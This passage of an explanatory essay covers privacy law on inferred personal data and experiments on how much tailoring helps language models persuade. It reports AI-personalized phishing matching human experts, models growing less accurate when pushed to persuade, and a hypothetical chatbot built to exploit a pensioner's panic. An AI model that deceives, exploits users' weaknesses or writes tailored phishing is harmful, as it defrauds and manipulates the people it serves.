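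The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal on November 19. *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025) reported that the chair of the board of European data protection authorities was "quite relieved." The proposal still contained a related change, under which information would not count as personal data for a company that can't reasonably identify the person it concerns. It also allowed for leftover sensitive data in AI training sets. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued that the proposal would still weaken protection for inferred sensitive data.

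None of this is law yet. On October 21, 2026, the EU's member states agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations on a final text can start once the European Parliament adopts its own position. *Plenary round-up* (2026), from Parliament's research service, lists two other simplification packages among the main votes of the late November session, but not the Digital Omnibus. The GDPR's current rule therefore still applies, along with the court's broad reading of "revealing."

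### Inferences as personal information in California

California's privacy statute defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information "to create a profile about a consumer" reflecting, among other things, the consumer's characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, advised that consumers who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, including those the business generated itself and those it based on public records. The business does not have to disclose the algorithm it used to draw them.

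The word "profile" excludes trivial inferences, such as Bonta's example of a shop that works out a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel. But if the shop labels Joan a probable kidney patient to choose which advertisements to show her, she can ask to see the label and to have it corrected if it is wrong. Her right to deletion is weaker because it covers only information the business collected *from* her, and the shop inferred this label. California thus lets businesses draw inferences and gives consumers some means of finding out about them. This is closer to Wachter and Mittelstadt's right to challenge an inference than to their demand that businesses justify inferences in advance.

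### Two inferences that the EU AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some inferences outright. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that categorize individual people based on biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban applies whether or not the inferences are accurate. It doesn't cover health, so a system that looked for signs of kidney disease in a face would not violate it, though other laws would still apply.

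The Act also prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The preamble gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples, and bases the ban on the presumption of innocence. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity." That exception comes very close to Thomson's causal test. If a person were innocent, their fingerprints probably wouldn't be on a stolen car, but their debts would be the same.

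Because the ban applies only to predictions based "solely" on a profile, a police force could argue that adding one old arrest record takes its system outside the ban. The ban also covers only predictions about people, so it generally doesn't apply to a system that predicts burglaries street by street, even if officers then stop everyone who lives on a flagged street.

The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act became law in July 2026. It leaves both bans in place and adds one on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), it also postpones the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, many inferences that affect people's jobs and loans will be subject to the GDPR but not to those requirements.

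Neither ban covers someone who pastes a stranger's forum posts into a chatbot and asks whether the writer is gay, because one ban is limited to biometric data and the other to predicting crime. An employer who did this would have to comply with the GDPR, but a curious neighbour may not, because the GDPR exempts individuals who process data for purely personal purposes.

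## How much tailoring adds to persuasion

Microtargeting means fitting a persuasive message to the known or inferred traits of its recipient. Suppose a campaign wants Joan Pritchard to support a new regional hospital. It could show her the online advertisement about waiting times that everyone else sees or, if it has inferred that she has kidney disease, one about the hospital's dialysis unit.

A chatbot can also adapt to Joan during a conversation without knowing anything about her beforehand. If she types that the hospital sounds fine but she doesn't drive, it can tell her about the new bus route. Microtargeting requires an existing file on her, so evidence that one method works is only weak evidence that the other does.

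### Comparing a tailored message with a generic one

To find out what microtargeting adds, researchers need a good generic message for comparison. The fairest method is to have the same model write both messages, with and without the recipient's details, and to decide at random who gets which:

effect of tailoring = opinion change after the tailored message − opinion change after the generic message

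Comparing the tailored message with no message at all would credit tailoring with everything the argument achieved by itself.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) made this comparison with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote most participants a message of about 200 words in favour of one of four political positions. For some participants, it received between one and nine correct facts about the reader, such as age, religion, occupation and party. For others, it received incorrect facts, and for others still, no facts. A control group read no message. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion compared with the control group.

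| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the correctly tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.226). They did significantly worse on China and NATO. Each extra fact given to GPT-4 added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

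The NATO results show why tailored messages should be compared with a generic one. Researchers who compared only correct and incorrect tailoring would have concluded that a good match adds 4.66 points. But the tailored messages did 2.75 points worse than the generic one. The 4.66-point difference mostly reflects how badly the mismatched messages did.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments for a position may depend on the issue rather than the audience. GPT-4 may represent particular groups' beliefs inaccurately. Or it may identify the most common view in a group correctly but write as if everyone in the group held it, which readers could find stereotyped or off-putting. The third explanation is a version of the reference-class problem, because a message written for 67-year-old women with Joan's religion and party may still not suit Joan.

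*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on how schools handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each person's view. A single generic message had about the same effect as a single message tailored to the person's background and views, and most of the approaches tested moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between approaches, so tailoring could still have had a smaller benefit.

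### Personality and moral values

Age and party may be the wrong traits to use. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz made this objection to the first study, arguing that a null result was to be expected from "simple sociodemographics." Their own research matched messages to personality and moral values. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with a total of 1,788 people. In the first experiment, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone ads, such as one that GPT-3 had written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet." More extraverted people tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts. Openness and conscientiousness also predicted which ads people liked, but agreeableness didn't. In a follow-up, these preferences largely persisted even when the researchers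 told people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities.

Matz and colleagues conclude that personalized messages have significantly more influence than generic ones. But most of their experiments compared ads written for different kinds of people, so they have the same problem as the comparison between correct and incorrect tailoring on NATO. Only the last experiment, with 297 people and ads for a weekend in Rome and Nike trainers, compared personalized ads with generic ones.

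Most of the experiments also measured how persuasive people found a message, which can differ from whether it persuaded them. In one, 320 people each saw one iPhone ad and one speech about the climate. They rated the matching messages as more effective, but a match didn't significantly change what they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), which tested political ads matched to personality, also relied on readers' ratings of how persuasive the ads were. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the same gap in conversations about charity, where changing a chatbot's style affected people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they gave.

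Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that richer data might work better, but pointed out that traits such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes. They added that campaigns have this information, unlike personality scores. That second point is weaker now that software can estimate personality from someone's posts and likes. Even so, a full profile isn't necessarily more useful. In early tests, Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT added several personality traits together instead of combining them into one picture of a person, so they gave it only each person's most distinctive trait.

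### Donation appeals with the wrong reader in mind

Donations are a harder test of persuasion than ratings, because giving costs the participant money. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed participants six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set, one post was generic, one was tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to a different sort of person. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

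In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, personalized posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly personalized ones. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent per post.

That gain may have come mostly from the human-written posts rather than the model's. Caffier and colleagues used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments but different human writers. The first group had studied behavioural science and wrote for all sorts of people, while the second wrote personalized appeals for people like themselves. This explanation is only a possibility, because the experiment found no significant evidence that personalization worked better for one kind of author than the other. But it fits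 readers' ratings of persuasiveness on a seven-point scale, where the model's personalized posts averaged 4.93 and its generic posts 4.94. Its wrongly personalized posts averaged 4.55.

A campaign that infers its readers' traits may get them wrong and send mismatched messages, a risk that generic messages avoid. If this happens often, the losses could outweigh any gains from the messages that match.

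### Debates with and without personal data

The largest benefit of tailoring was found in a trial of live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

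When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than when two people debated without such facts (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a person with a model. GPT-4 without the facts had odds 21.9% higher than a person's, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing the two gives a rough estimate of what the facts added:

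1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

Personal data thus raised GPT-4's odds of persuading its opponent by about 49%. The difference was significant (*P* = 0.04), but it is based on 300 debates, half with the data and half without. GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was also not significant on topics where people tended to hold strong opinions, which often matter most in an election.

People who received the same six facts about their opponents were no more persuasive than people who didn't. It's also hard to tell how GPT-4 used the facts, because across the debates as a whole its arguments had much the same tone, length and vocabulary with or without them. Salvi and colleagues do, however, give examples of individual debates in which it used them effectively.

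### Personalization against training and prompting

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested personalization alongside other ways of making a model persuasive. In it, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with British adults. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, while *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a summary of the version later published in *Science*, reports 42,357. The effects below come from the preprint.

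The researchers tried three methods of personalization. They told the model what the person thought about the issue and why, trained models on conversations paired with further facts about the person, such as age and political party, and used the same information to select replies. Averaged over all three, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment.

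| Change | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to emphasize facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, for freely available models | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a message from it | 2.94 |
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a message from it | 3.60 |

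Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the main model produced at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. This helped freely available models much more than models that companies such as OpenAI had already refined, which gained only 0.63 points on average. So for the refined models, this kind of persuasion training was barely more useful than personalization. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had refined them were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

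Information seems to explain much of the models' persuasiveness. A model told just to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, compared with 10.60 for one told to emphasize facts and evidence. Personalization added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the 8.34. When told to emphasize facts and evidence, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across instructions, each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

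Personalization costs a campaign almost nothing, so even 0.43 points is worth having. But changing one instruction costs even less, works about five times as well and requires no personal data.

### What conversation adds

The 0.43-point gain reflects only the information the model received in advance. Even the "non-personalized" models could read the person's replies, so if Joan said that she didn't drive, they could bring up the bus. The effect might be small because people soon reveal whatever a profile would have contained.

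The effect of adapting to what someone says is therefore more likely to show up in the advantage of a conversation over a message. But the conversations also gave the model time to make many more claims, since they lasted nine minutes on average and the message was only 200 words long. A cleaner test, which none of these trials ran, would give some people a live conversation and others a series of replies that the model had written for somebody else, equal in length and number of claims.

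Argyle and colleagues found that a six-turn exchange in which GPT-4 argued its case was no more persuasive than one generic message. They also tried motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. GPT-4 asked questions and reflected on the answers, with instructions not to introduce new arguments. This approach came closest to pure adaptation, and it was often the least persuasive. Results were similar in the British conversations, where telling models to present a position in terms of moral values, or to use deep canvassing, which relies on listening and shared experience, worked worse than just telling them to be persuasive.

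A model may therefore persuade best when it uses a person's replies to decide which information to give next. That would fit the result of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), whose human competitors included four world debating champions. A champion can listen at least as carefully as a model but can't recall and type facts as quickly. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the models' advantage comes from adapting to replies and how much from producing more information.

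### Why the trials disagree

The trials used different traits, topics, comparisons and measures, and tailoring seems to work better in some combinations than others. An extravert may well prefer a livelier phone ad, since choosing a phone involves little argument, but whether to support NATO depends more on reasons that apply to everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts found a small, non-significant gain on digital privacy and large losses on two other issues, so the result of a single-topic study could depend heavily on the topic chosen.

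Message length may matter too. In the debates, Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. That left room for one argument, and information about the audience could help GPT-4 choose it well. The British conversations had room for dozens of claims, so a model could include the argument that appealed to a particular person without identifying it in advance.

The size of the trials explains some of the disagreement as well. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

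*n* ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's opinion changes, a measure of how much they vary, and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. This gives them about an 80% chance of detecting it. If σ is 10 percentage points, they need 400 people per group to detect a benefit of 2 points, but about 8,700 to detect one of 0.43. Most trials of tailoring are far too small for that. Some will miss a real but small benefit, and those that do find a significant one will tend to overstate it, because in a small trial only a large estimate reaches significance. The 49% gain in the debates may be an example.

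There have been too few trials of tailoring for pooling them to help. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covered only one study that explicitly used personalization.

The best estimate for political persuasion is that tailoring an argument to a short profile adds some effect, but much less than a good generic argument achieves. This may not hold for richer profiles, because the models tested were given at most a dozen or so facts about a person, plus a few sentences of explanation. A chatbot that stores a year of Joan's conversations could draw on what she fears and whose opinion she trusts. Hackenburg and Margetts expected their result to be a lower bound on what later models could do with personal data.

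### When a personal detail makes a lie believable

Fraud depends on tailoring in a different way, because personal details can make a false sender believable. A political message about dialysis might interest Joan, but it doesn't prove anything about who sent it. An email that mentions her appointment at the kidney clinic next Tuesday seems to come from the clinic, because a stranger shouldn't know about it.

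The political trials mostly excluded this effect. Argyle and colleagues, and Hackenburg and Margetts, told GPT-4 not to mention the traits it was using, because people dislike being targeted. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes between signalling to people that a message is meant for them and fitting its content to them. The political trials tested fitted content, but fraudsters often rely on the signal, so a small effect on opinions isn't evidence that tailored fraud is harmless.

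In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic and colleagues (2007) sent Indiana University students emails that tried to get them to enter their university password on another website. When the email appeared to come from a friend, 72% did so, compared with 16% when it appeared to come from an unknown person at the university. The researchers had found the friendships on public social media pages. The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of one personal detail, and suggests that such a detail can more than quadruple the success rate.

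Language models can now find such details and write the email. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested personalized phishing emails on 101 people. They recorded how many clicked a link:

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Personalized by a human expert | 54% |
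| Personalized by AI alone | 54% |
| Personalized by AI with human help | 56% |

These percentages are rough because the study had only about a hundred people in four groups. The difference between 12% and 54% also doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the ordinary emails were not generic versions of the AI's emails and may have been worse in other ways. Someone who clicks a link has also not yet lost any money. The more secure finding is that AI alone did about as well as a human expert. Personalizing an email used to take an expert's time, which limited how many people a fraudster could approach this way.

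Mistakes probably matter even more in fraud than in politics. A wrongly tailored donation appeal is a little less persuasive, but an email about an appointment that Joan doesn't have may reveal the fraud. A fraudster therefore gains more than a campaign does from accurate private information, and loses more if Joan's clinic keeps its records secure.

### European rules on political targeting

The EU's main rule on political microtargeting, Regulation 2024/900, has applied since October 10, 2025. Anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertising must have collected it from the person concerned, with that person's explicit consent to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, advertisers may not profile people using the sensitive data that the GDPR specially protects, including health data. The regulation would bar the hospital campaign from showing Joan the dialysis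 advertisement, because the campaign inferred her kidney disease from her posts. Political parties may still send messages to their own members. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU.

The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address an advertisement only to certain people, or to exclude them. This includes choosing who receives a message. The trials didn't test that choice, because the researchers tried to persuade everyone they recruited. A campaign could gain more from finding the few undecided voters than from rewording its message for each of them.

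The rule also serves purposes that have little to do with persuasive power. It protects private information and makes it harder for a campaign to promise Joan a dialysis unit while telling her neighbour that the money will go to maternity care. Measuring how far opinions moved would not detect the loss of privacy or the conflicting promises.

But the rule does little to restrict what the British study found most effective, because a campaign needs no personal data to give every voter the same 25 claims. The advertisement would need a label naming the sponsor, but the regulation doesn't require the claims to be true. A label could still make people more cautious. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people often overlook personalized ads inside a chatbot's answers, but trust the answers less once someone points the ads out.

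It's less clear how the regulation applies to conversation. If a party puts a chatbot on its website, the chatbot's replies to visitors could count as political advertising. But a visitor who opens the chat has chosen to receive the message, and the chatbot may have only the information she types. Adapting a reply to her answer doesn't easily fit a definition based on whom an advertisement addresses.

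### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

Two bans in the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, apply to persuasion more generally. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The first ban also requires that the technique appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision.

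Neither ban depends on whether the system used a profile. A chatbot that told a thousand people the same deliberate lie to get them to stop taking their medicine could violate the first ban. The second is closer to a rule about individualization, since it would cover a chatbot that worked out that Joan was in debt and pressed her to take a ruinous loan. The second ban doesn't require deception, so the chatbot could violate it even if everything it told her was accurate.

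Political persuasion by information will usually fall outside both. An accurate argument helps people make an informed decision, however many facts it contains. A false one might count as deceptive, but the models in the British study weren't told to lie. They became less accurate when the researchers trained or told them to be more persuasive. A regulator would have to decide whether a developer who knew this had used a "purposefully" deceptive technique. The regulator would also have to show significant harm, which is difficult when someone has only changed their mind about a policy.

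The Act's rules on high-risk systems address the mechanism more directly, because they require an appropriate level of accuracy from AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, and a general chatbot that discusses politics would probably not count as intended to influence votes.

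## Whether individualization is a sound marker of risk

Many licensing and device rules treat tailoring as a sign of danger, though the EU's bans on manipulation do not. An AI developer might also treat it this way when deciding what its model should answer. Rule-makers need some such sign because harm comes after the answer and often goes unrecorded. Individualization is a sound marker if tailored answers lead to more harm than otherwise similar general answers, and if a rule that relies on it blocks few harmless answers and misses few dangerous ones.

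Four arguments support treating individualization as a marker of risk, and each can fail without affecting the others. Tailored answers may lead the listener to rely on them, remove the last obstacle to action, reveal the listener's intentions to the speaker, or exploit the listener's particular weaknesses.

### Reliance on a tailored answer

If an answer begins by mentioning Joan's age, her kidneys and her lisinopril, she may assume there is nothing left to check and be less likely to notice a mistake than if she were reading a leaflet.

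In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested part of this argument with investments. They asked 240 people to rank three unnamed pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it framed its arguments around their demographic details and values, while its recommendation, evidence and order of argument stayed the same. This raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the chatbot's ranking. These participants felt more influenced but did not rate the chatbot as more correct or more trustworthy.

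That is good evidence of influence but not of harm. The researchers chose stocks for which several rankings were defensible, so a participant who moved towards the chatbot's ranking hadn't made a mistake. They also didn't measure whether participants checked the chatbot's reasons.

The experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* points the other way. Its 407 participants decided whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier. A chatbot then gave everyone the same arguments against the experts, in some conditions adding analogies from the participant's work or hobbies. In every condition, most people who had approved the budget then rejected it, and the analogies made no detectable difference to how many did. The untailored chatbot changed people's confidence the most.

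The difference between the two kinds of tailoring may explain the different results. A person's values and circumstances affect which stock suits them, whereas an analogy to gardening has nothing to do with floods. The argument from reliance therefore seems to hold best when the particulars matter to the decision, as they do for Joan. But people can rely heavily on an answer that contains nothing about them. One possible reason, noted in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), is that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

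### The last obstacle to acting

Many people who have general knowledge fail when they try to apply it. Help with their particular difficulty can enable them to succeed, as it might for an expert who is stuck on one step of ten.

Computer security provides a clean test, because one can keep the particulars fixed and change only the help. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, grade requests by how much of an attack the model would carry out. Four of their examples concern the same private program:

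- Checking it for syntax errors contributes almost nothing to an attack.
- Searching it for common security flaws makes a minimal contribution.
- Searching for flaws and writing code to exploit them makes a meaningful contribution.
- Doing all this, then finding targets and running the code against them, amounts to nearly the whole attack.

All four requests are equally individualized, but the first is harmless. Answering the second also gives the program's owner the list of flaws to repair. So the argument holds when somebody has a harmful plan and the missing step depends on the plan's details, but it doesn't justify distrusting every answer about a person's own project.

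### Knowing what the listener intends

An adviser can find out what a particular person plans to do, which a publisher seldom knows about its readers. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh describes a man who asks a retired burglar how to disable a particular alarm. The retired burglar urges him to give up the plan but explains the method anyway, out of friendship. Volokh thinks the retired burglar deserves as much punishment as someone who wanted the crime to happen, because the advice has practically no use except the burglary. An article about the same alarm might help burglars too, but it would also alert owners and manufacturers to the weakness.

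However, the burglar learns his friend's purpose from the conversation, not from tailoring the advice. Like the chemist with her book, he would know just as much about that purpose if he handed over the manufacturer's manual instead. The argument therefore supports a rule based on what the speaker knows, and such a rule would sometimes cover an untailored answer.

With a chatbot, tailoring and purpose are less closely connected. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 users who send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Each detail added to the message narrows the group of people likely to send it. Many curious people might ask how burglar alarms fail, but far fewer would ask how to disable the alarm in a particular house while its owners are on holiday.

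Details can thus reveal a bad purpose, but a user can leave them out. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, introduced differently, and the models refused one and complied with the other. They therefore propose judging a request by how often legitimate users would make one like it, rather than by its stated intent.

### Using a person's weaknesses

Since June 2026, ChatGPT has let users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" to personalize its answers. Suppose a less scrupulous firm, which earns commission on an expensive savings product, offers Joan a chatbot with the same access. Her records show that she has twice sold investments in a panic after the market fell. The firm sets the chatbot to offer her the product the next time the market falls, with an accurate forecast of when her money might run out. A newspaper advertisement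 for the product could have made the same forecast for a typical pensioner, but she would probably have seen it on a calmer day.

An honest adviser could use the same records to warn her against selling. The argument therefore holds when whoever controls the chatbot gains from her mistake, but it is much weaker when their interests match hers.

The chatbot might influence Joan even if she doubts its advice. In the stock experiment, people whose first ranking was further from the chatbot's moved their rankings more towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. This could be partly because they had further to move. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were more susceptible.

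### Harm from general information

The case against the marker begins with answers it would miss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." The definition doesn't mention who receives the information or how closely it fits them. Three of his categories show how little tailoring a danger may require:

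- A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The blueprint is detailed, but it is general knowledge because it would serve anyone with the means to use it.
- An *idea hazard* needs no such detail. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction could have been enough guidance for a capable team.
- An *attention hazard* can arise even when the information is already public. Somebody who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and a public discussion of the most effective one saves them the search.

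Attention hazards also make restrictions risky, because trying to hide an idea can draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He catalogues hazards without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of information, so his paper is not an argument for secrecy. But it shows that a rule against tailored answers could leave some of the most dangerous information unrestricted.

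A general message can also cause more harm simply by reaching more people:

expected harm = people reached × chance of harm × severity

Suppose one reader in 1,000 stops taking a necessary medicine after reading a false general article, compared with one in 50 after a false message tailored to them. If a million people read the article and 2,000 receive the tailored message, 1,000 people stop because of the article and 40 because of the message. The article does 25 times as much damage, even though the tailored message is 20 times as effective per reader. A supporter of the marker can reply that a model could now tailor the message for all million readers, and 20,000 would stop. As with phishing emails, the labour of tailoring used to limit how many people a tailored message reached, and rules that did not account for tailoring may have depended on that limit.

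A rule based on this marker would also stop many answers that prevent harm because they are individualized. Joan needs a tailored answer because the general one is wrong for her, and information about the user often makes a model's medical advice safer. The program's owner needs to know the particular flaw to repair it, not just that programs tend to have flaws.

Finally, individualization is a matter of degree, so someone must set a threshold. Joan can avoid a threshold set at a single person by asking hypothetically, while one set at small groups would catch the National Kidney Foundation's warnings. Other markers, such as severity, also have degrees, but rewording a question about a plague doesn't change how severe the plague would be.

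### Five other markers

Severity of harm is the most obvious alternative to individualization as a marker of risk. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) excerpted an essay that reviews American cases on speech crimes and finds that, in all but one, the speech had caused serious social harm or had an obvious potential to. The essay argues that courts should require such harm for every speech crime.

Volokh is warier in his own article and would let severity alone justify restrictions only for extraordinary harms, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths in one incident. A rule that let the government restrict any publication that could help someone commit a violent crime would cover chemistry textbooks, crime novels and news reports that name a witness. He also expects that courts would gradually lower a moderate threshold. Judges who had upheld a ban on bomb-making instructions might find it hard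 to reject a ban on drug-making instructions, and then one on instructions for breaking into computers.

Actionable detail measures how much of a task an answer does for the person asking. Volokh contrasts instructions for making a silencer with advice not to brag about one's crimes. Linder and colleagues use a more exact scale for attacks, which they combine with the expertise a person would otherwise need. This marker often gives the same result as individualization, because fitting an answer to a case usually adds detail. But a blueprint can be detailed without being fitted to anyone in particular, and an idea hazard contains hardly any detail.

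Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use an idea close to counterfactual impact to assess models that anyone can download. They define a model's marginal risk as the risk it adds beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

Their method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them.

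In one of two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk of software that finds security flaws automatically to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones. That judgment applied to the models of early 2024 and assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Two years later, Linder and colleagues report that models now make it easier both to find flaws and to exploit them, so the earlier judgment is no longer reliable.

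In the other example, people used models to make sexual images of specific individuals without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. Individualization was not new, since people had long made such images with Photoshop. The models added risk by making it easier, because once somebody had adapted an open model to a particular person, users with little skill could produce the images.

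The same subtraction can isolate tailoring if the general answer serves as the baseline:

marginal risk of tailoring = risk with the tailored answer − risk with the general answer

A supporter of the marker has to show that this difference is usually positive, but it is negative for Joan, and nobody has measured it for laboratory work.

Volokh argues that restricting information is less futile when it concerns a particular person or place. Bomb-making instructions are available on many websites, and reducing the number from fifty to five would barely hinder a determined reader. A password or a witness's name may appear nowhere else, so keeping it private protects somebody. He considers such facts no less valuable than general knowledge, since people often need the details of one case to expose an injustice.

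This argument is weaker for facts a model infers than for secrets somebody leaks. If one company's model refuses to work out a commuter's city from her public posts, another model can still do it, so the refusal protects her only if the person looking for her gives up.

Intent matters a great deal morally but is difficult to use as a test. Volokh rejects it for published material, partly because courts would have to guess at a speaker's purpose. He points out that many people who posted copies of a manual for contract killers apparently did so to protest against censorship. For a chatbot's developer, there is the added problem that users can lie about their intent.

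Joan's question about her own kidneys differs from an insurer's because Joan is the person affected and she consents. People may take risks with their own health that nobody else may take for them. But consent means little from someone who doesn't understand the risk or is in crisis, and answering without consent is not always wrong. Bostrom notes that information can harm a criminal by helping the police arrest him, and that this can be good.

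### Four cases compared

The table applies individualization and the five other markers to a typical version of each case. The entries are judgments, and most of them could change if the facts were different.

| Marker | A dose for the asker | A stranger's home city | A political message for one voter | Troubleshooting of a hazardous procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualization | High: about and for the asker | High: about the stranger | High: for the voter | High: for a task |
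| Severity | Possibly fatal, for one person | Usually low, but grave if a stalker is asking | Low for each voter | Possibly many deaths |
| Actionable detail | High | Low: a city is not an address | Low | High |
| Counterfactual impact | Low if a pharmacist is available | High if nobody else would have looked | Low: a generic message does nearly as well | High for a stuck expert, uncertain for a novice |
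| Intent | Usually harmless | Often unclear | Known, and usually lawful | Usually legitimate, but hard to verify |
| Consent of the person affected | Yes | No | Usually no | No, if outsiders are at risk |

Individualization is high in every column, so it alone can't separate Joan's dose from the hazardous procedure. Severity separates them, but it also ranks the dose above the stranger's home city, even though most people would want a chatbot to answer Joan and hesitate about the stranger. Consent ranks those two more sensibly. But consent alone groups the political message with the hazardous procedure, which is absurd, so severity must count too.

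The counterfactual impact of inferring the stranger's city depends on the baseline, as in the Beam trial. A model that infers the city may reveal much more than a web search would, but nothing more than a rival model that would give the same answer.

A workable rule therefore has to combine markers, as Volokh's does. He would allow the government to restrict speech that substantially helps crime if any of three conditions holds: the speaker knowingly gives it to a few people who are likely to use it criminally; it has virtually no lawful use, like a published list of passwords; or it could help cause an extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear attack. Only the first condition resembles individualization, and even that one depends mostly on what the speaker knows. His rule concerns what a government may punish, so a developer could reasonably refuse more than it covers.

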